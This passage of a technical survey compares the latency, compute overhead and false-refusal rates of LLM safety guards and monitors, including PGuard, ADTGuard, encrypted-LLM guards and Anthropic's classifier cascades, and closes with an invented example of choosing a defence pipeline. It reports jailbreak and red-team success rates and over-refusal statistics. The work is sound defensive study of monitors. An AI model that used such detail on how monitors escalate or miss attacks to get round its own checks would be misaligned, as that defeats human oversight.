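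*PGuard* reports a test under heavier load, with its monitor running inside a model with 122 billion parameters on four GPUs handling eight requests at once. The monitor reduced throughput by 0.8% to 2.3%. The loss was similar for a model with 9 billion parameters, so the size of the LLM does not explain why this overhead is so much lower than *ADTGuard*'s. Engineering explains part of the difference. One version of the monitor originally reduced throughput by 4.6% to 5.3% on three models, but changes such as calculating a risk score only every few tokens and copying the scores off the GPU while the model kept working cut the loss to between 1.5% and 2.0%. A separate large guard model, by contrast, raised the total cost of serving to as much as 2.7 times that of the LLM alone.

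False refusals varied far more than speed. With the same thresholds, one version of *PGuard* flagged 0.4% of requests in Alpaca, a set of simple written instructions, and 7.1% in WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. Both sets are supposed to be harmless, but some of the flagged WildChat conversations may have been harmful.

*PGuard* also tested the cascade described earlier. On Alpaca, the monitor flagged 0.215% of answers, so the slower guard model had to read only about two in a thousand. It cleared about three-quarters of those, leaving 0.056% of all answers blocked. On jailbreak prompts, the cascade raised the overall score from 95.2 to 96.7, entirely by reducing false alarms.

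### No added delay, but a second GPU

In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran guards beside an LLM that used homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on encrypted data it cannot read. Because the operator cannot see the prompts, both the guard and the step that replaces a harmful answer with a refusal also have to work on encrypted text.

The LLM ran on one H200 GPU and the guard on another. All three guards finished before the LLM had written its answer of up to 200 tokens, so adding a guard did not make the user wait longer, but it did use a second GPU.

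| Guard | Extra memory | Mean attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.0% | |
| Llama Guard | about 140 GiB | 7.1% | 1.83% |
| JBShield | about 5 GiB | 11.0% | 0.06% |
| GradSafe | about 110 GiB | 10.8% | 0.17% |

Llama Guard can avoid the extra memory by sharing encrypted batches with the LLM, but each batch then holds eight requests instead of sixteen, so serving the same number of requests takes twice as many batches. JBShield used little memory and refused almost no harmless prompts, but it did not lower attack success.

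The zero delay depends on the LLM being slow when it processes encrypted text. With unencrypted text, an LLM may produce its first words in about 100 ms, as Qwen3-8B did in the *ADTGuard* test, which leaves a guard far less time.

### Anthropic's classifiers on real traffic

Anthropic has published overhead figures for two generations of safeguards around its Claude models. The first, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, uses one classifier to check the request and another to check the answer as it streams. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. According to Anthropic's summary, the classifiers lowered jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4% in automated tests.

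The red-team result and the overhead figures come from different versions of this system. According to a secondary account, NeuronFeed's *Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers Block 95% of AI Jailbreak Attempts*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. An updated version increased computing by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That increase, about 19 refusals, was not statistically significant, but a real increase of that size is still possible and would mean 3,800 more refusals a day in a service with a million daily conversations.

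Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the second generation's extra computing at about 1%, much less than the first's. A summary by the vendor OwnYourAI breaks the change down by step. The vulnerability rates it lists for the first three designs match those that Cunningham and colleagues published, which makes its other columns more credible.

| Design | Cost of the safeguards (first row = 100) | Production traffic refused |
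|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two such classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading the request and the answer together nearly halved refusals but used 50% more compute. Putting a light classifier in front of the expensive one then cut compute by more than four-fifths. The last design replaces the light classifier with a probe, a very small classifier that uses values Claude has already computed while writing its answer. Because the probe escalates suspicious exchanges instead of refusing them, it can have a low threshold without annoying users. If the original safeguards added 23.7% to compute, 3.5% of that is 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's "about 1%".

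The last column of the table includes correct refusals, so it gives an upper limit on false refusals. With the probe, that limit is one in 2,000. The 0.073% in the first row is a total refusal rate, so it isn't comparable to the earlier increase of 0.38 points, which is a difference measured in a small sample.

For the final design, OwnYourAI reports 5 serious vulnerabilities per million attack queries, compared with 8.8 for the earlier cascade, and no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours of testing. Such rates depend on very few discoveries, so this difference could be due to chance. Cunningham and colleagues also note that OpenAI uses a similar two-tier arrangement for biology, in which a fast classifier first determines whether a conversation is about biology.

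### Which figures can be compared

The table collects the main results. A dash means that the sources used here give no figure.

| System | What was measured | Hardware | Load | Added cost | Statistic | Harmless inputs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardChain | Whole input pipeline | 32-core server and A100 GPU | One request at a time | 33 ms | Mean | About 18%, estimated from F1 |
| *Persona Guardrail* | One guard call | One accelerator | 5–50 calls a second | 19–25 ms; 57–61 ms; 77–104 ms | Median; P90; P99 | Under 1% in production |
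| *ADTGuard* | Monitor on an 8B model | One A800 GPU | One request at a time | 12.4% more time | Mean | 8.1% of safe answers in one benchmark |
| *PGuard* | Monitor on a 122B model | Four L20Z GPUs | Eight requests at once | 0.8–2.3% less throughput | Mean | 0.4% or 7.1% of requests, with a 9B model |
| *HE-Guardrail* with Llama Guard | Guard beside an encrypted LLM | Two H200 GPUs | Batches of up to 16 | No delay; 140 GiB or half the batch | Mean | 1.8% in two benchmarks |
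| Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 | Request and answer classifiers | — | Production sample for refusals | 23.7% more computing | Mean | 0.38 points more |
| Constitutional Classifiers, 2026 | Probe and classifier | — | Production traffic for refusals | About 1% more computing | Mean | At most 0.05% |

The safest comparisons are between rows of the same experiment, such as GuardChain with and without its patterns, or one guard call at 5 and at 50 calls a second. The overheads of Anthropic's four designs are also reasonably comparable, because the summary puts them on one scale.

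*ADTGuard* and *PGuard* do similar work, but the *ADTGuard* figure is the extra time for a single request, while the *PGuard* figure is the throughput lost under load. A monitor could noticeably delay one request yet take little throughput from a busy GPU because it uses spare capacity, or the reverse. The table therefore does not show that *PGuard* is five to fifteen times as efficient.

GuardChain's 33 ms is not directly comparable with Uber's 19 to 25 ms, because the first is a mean and the second is a median that covers only one of the two calls in each interaction. Anthropic's percentages measure computation and cannot be converted to milliseconds, because a probe that runs alongside the LLM may add almost no waiting time. Delays at a hosting service can also distort comparisons, as the 15-minute tasks in the earlier agent experiment suggested.

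The refusal rates are the least comparable figures, because a lower rate in one row can simply reflect easier traffic. *PGuard*'s rates differ by a factor of 19 between two collections of harmless requests, and *Persona Guardrail*'s benchmark rate is more than three times its production rate.

### Choosing a pipeline under two limits

Published figures can help a team shortlist defences, but the team has to test the candidates on its own traffic and hardware. Suppose its customer-service assistant receives 40 requests a second at peak, and the team decides that the defences may add at most 200 ms at P99 and wrongly refuse at most 1% of legitimate requests. Both limits apply to the whole pipeline, because a stage that meets them alone may leave too little room for the others.

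The reported latency percentile has to be high enough to include requests that reach the slowest stage. If a cascade sends 8% of requests to its guard model, P90 latency can be low even if every guard call takes five seconds. In GuardChain's first test, only 2% of prompts reached the GPU, so even P95 would have reflected little of the last stage's latency.

The team then proceeds in four steps.

1. **Run each candidate in shadow mode.** The pipeline processes copies of real requests at peak load, but its verdicts do not affect users. Uber introduces new guard policies this way before enforcing them on part of its traffic. If the pipeline rewrites prompts, the LLM also has to answer the rewritten copies, since some refusals come from the model and not from a filter.
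2. **Drop candidates that are too slow.** The team measures the added delay at P99, including network time and queues.
3. **Drop candidates that refuse too much.** People label a random sample until it contains 5,000 legitimate requests. The team compares the upper end of the 95% confidence interval with the limit, because the measured rate could be low by luck.
4. **Attack the remaining candidates.** The team uses adaptive attacks with the same budget for each, and prefers the pipeline with the lowest success rate.

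The table shows invented results for five candidates.

| Pipeline | Added delay, P99 | Legitimate requests refused (upper end of interval) | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normaliser and classifier | 15 ms | 0.4% (0.6%) | 41% |
| Normaliser, classifier, and guard for doubtful requests | 120 ms | 0.5% (0.7%) | 24% |
| Normaliser, and guard for every request | 140 ms | 0.6% (0.8%) | 18% |
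| The same, with a safety reminder in the prompt | 145 ms | 0.9% (1.2%) | Not tested |
| Normaliser, and guards for every request and answer | 290 ms | 0.7% (0.9%) | Not tested |

The last pipeline is too slow. The one with the safety reminder is fast enough, and its measured refusal rate is below 1%, but the true rate could be as high as 1.2%. The team could either label more requests to find out whether the true rate is below 1% or reject this pipeline. Of the three remaining pipelines, the one that runs the guard on every request lets the fewest attacks through.

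It also needs far more hardware than the cascade. If the classifier escalates a tenth of requests, the guard in the cascade handles four calls a second at peak instead of 40. With 300 attacks on each pipeline, the difference between 24% and 18% could still be due to chance. Running 1,000 attacks on each would normally settle whether the difference is real, and may cost less than the additional accelerators.

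If no candidate meets both limits, the team can try changing a stage before removing it. A guard that writes an explanation can return one token instead, and a classifier that causes many false refusals can escalate doubtful messages instead of blocking them. Either change produces a new pipeline with its own delays, refusals and weaknesses, so the team has to repeat all four steps.
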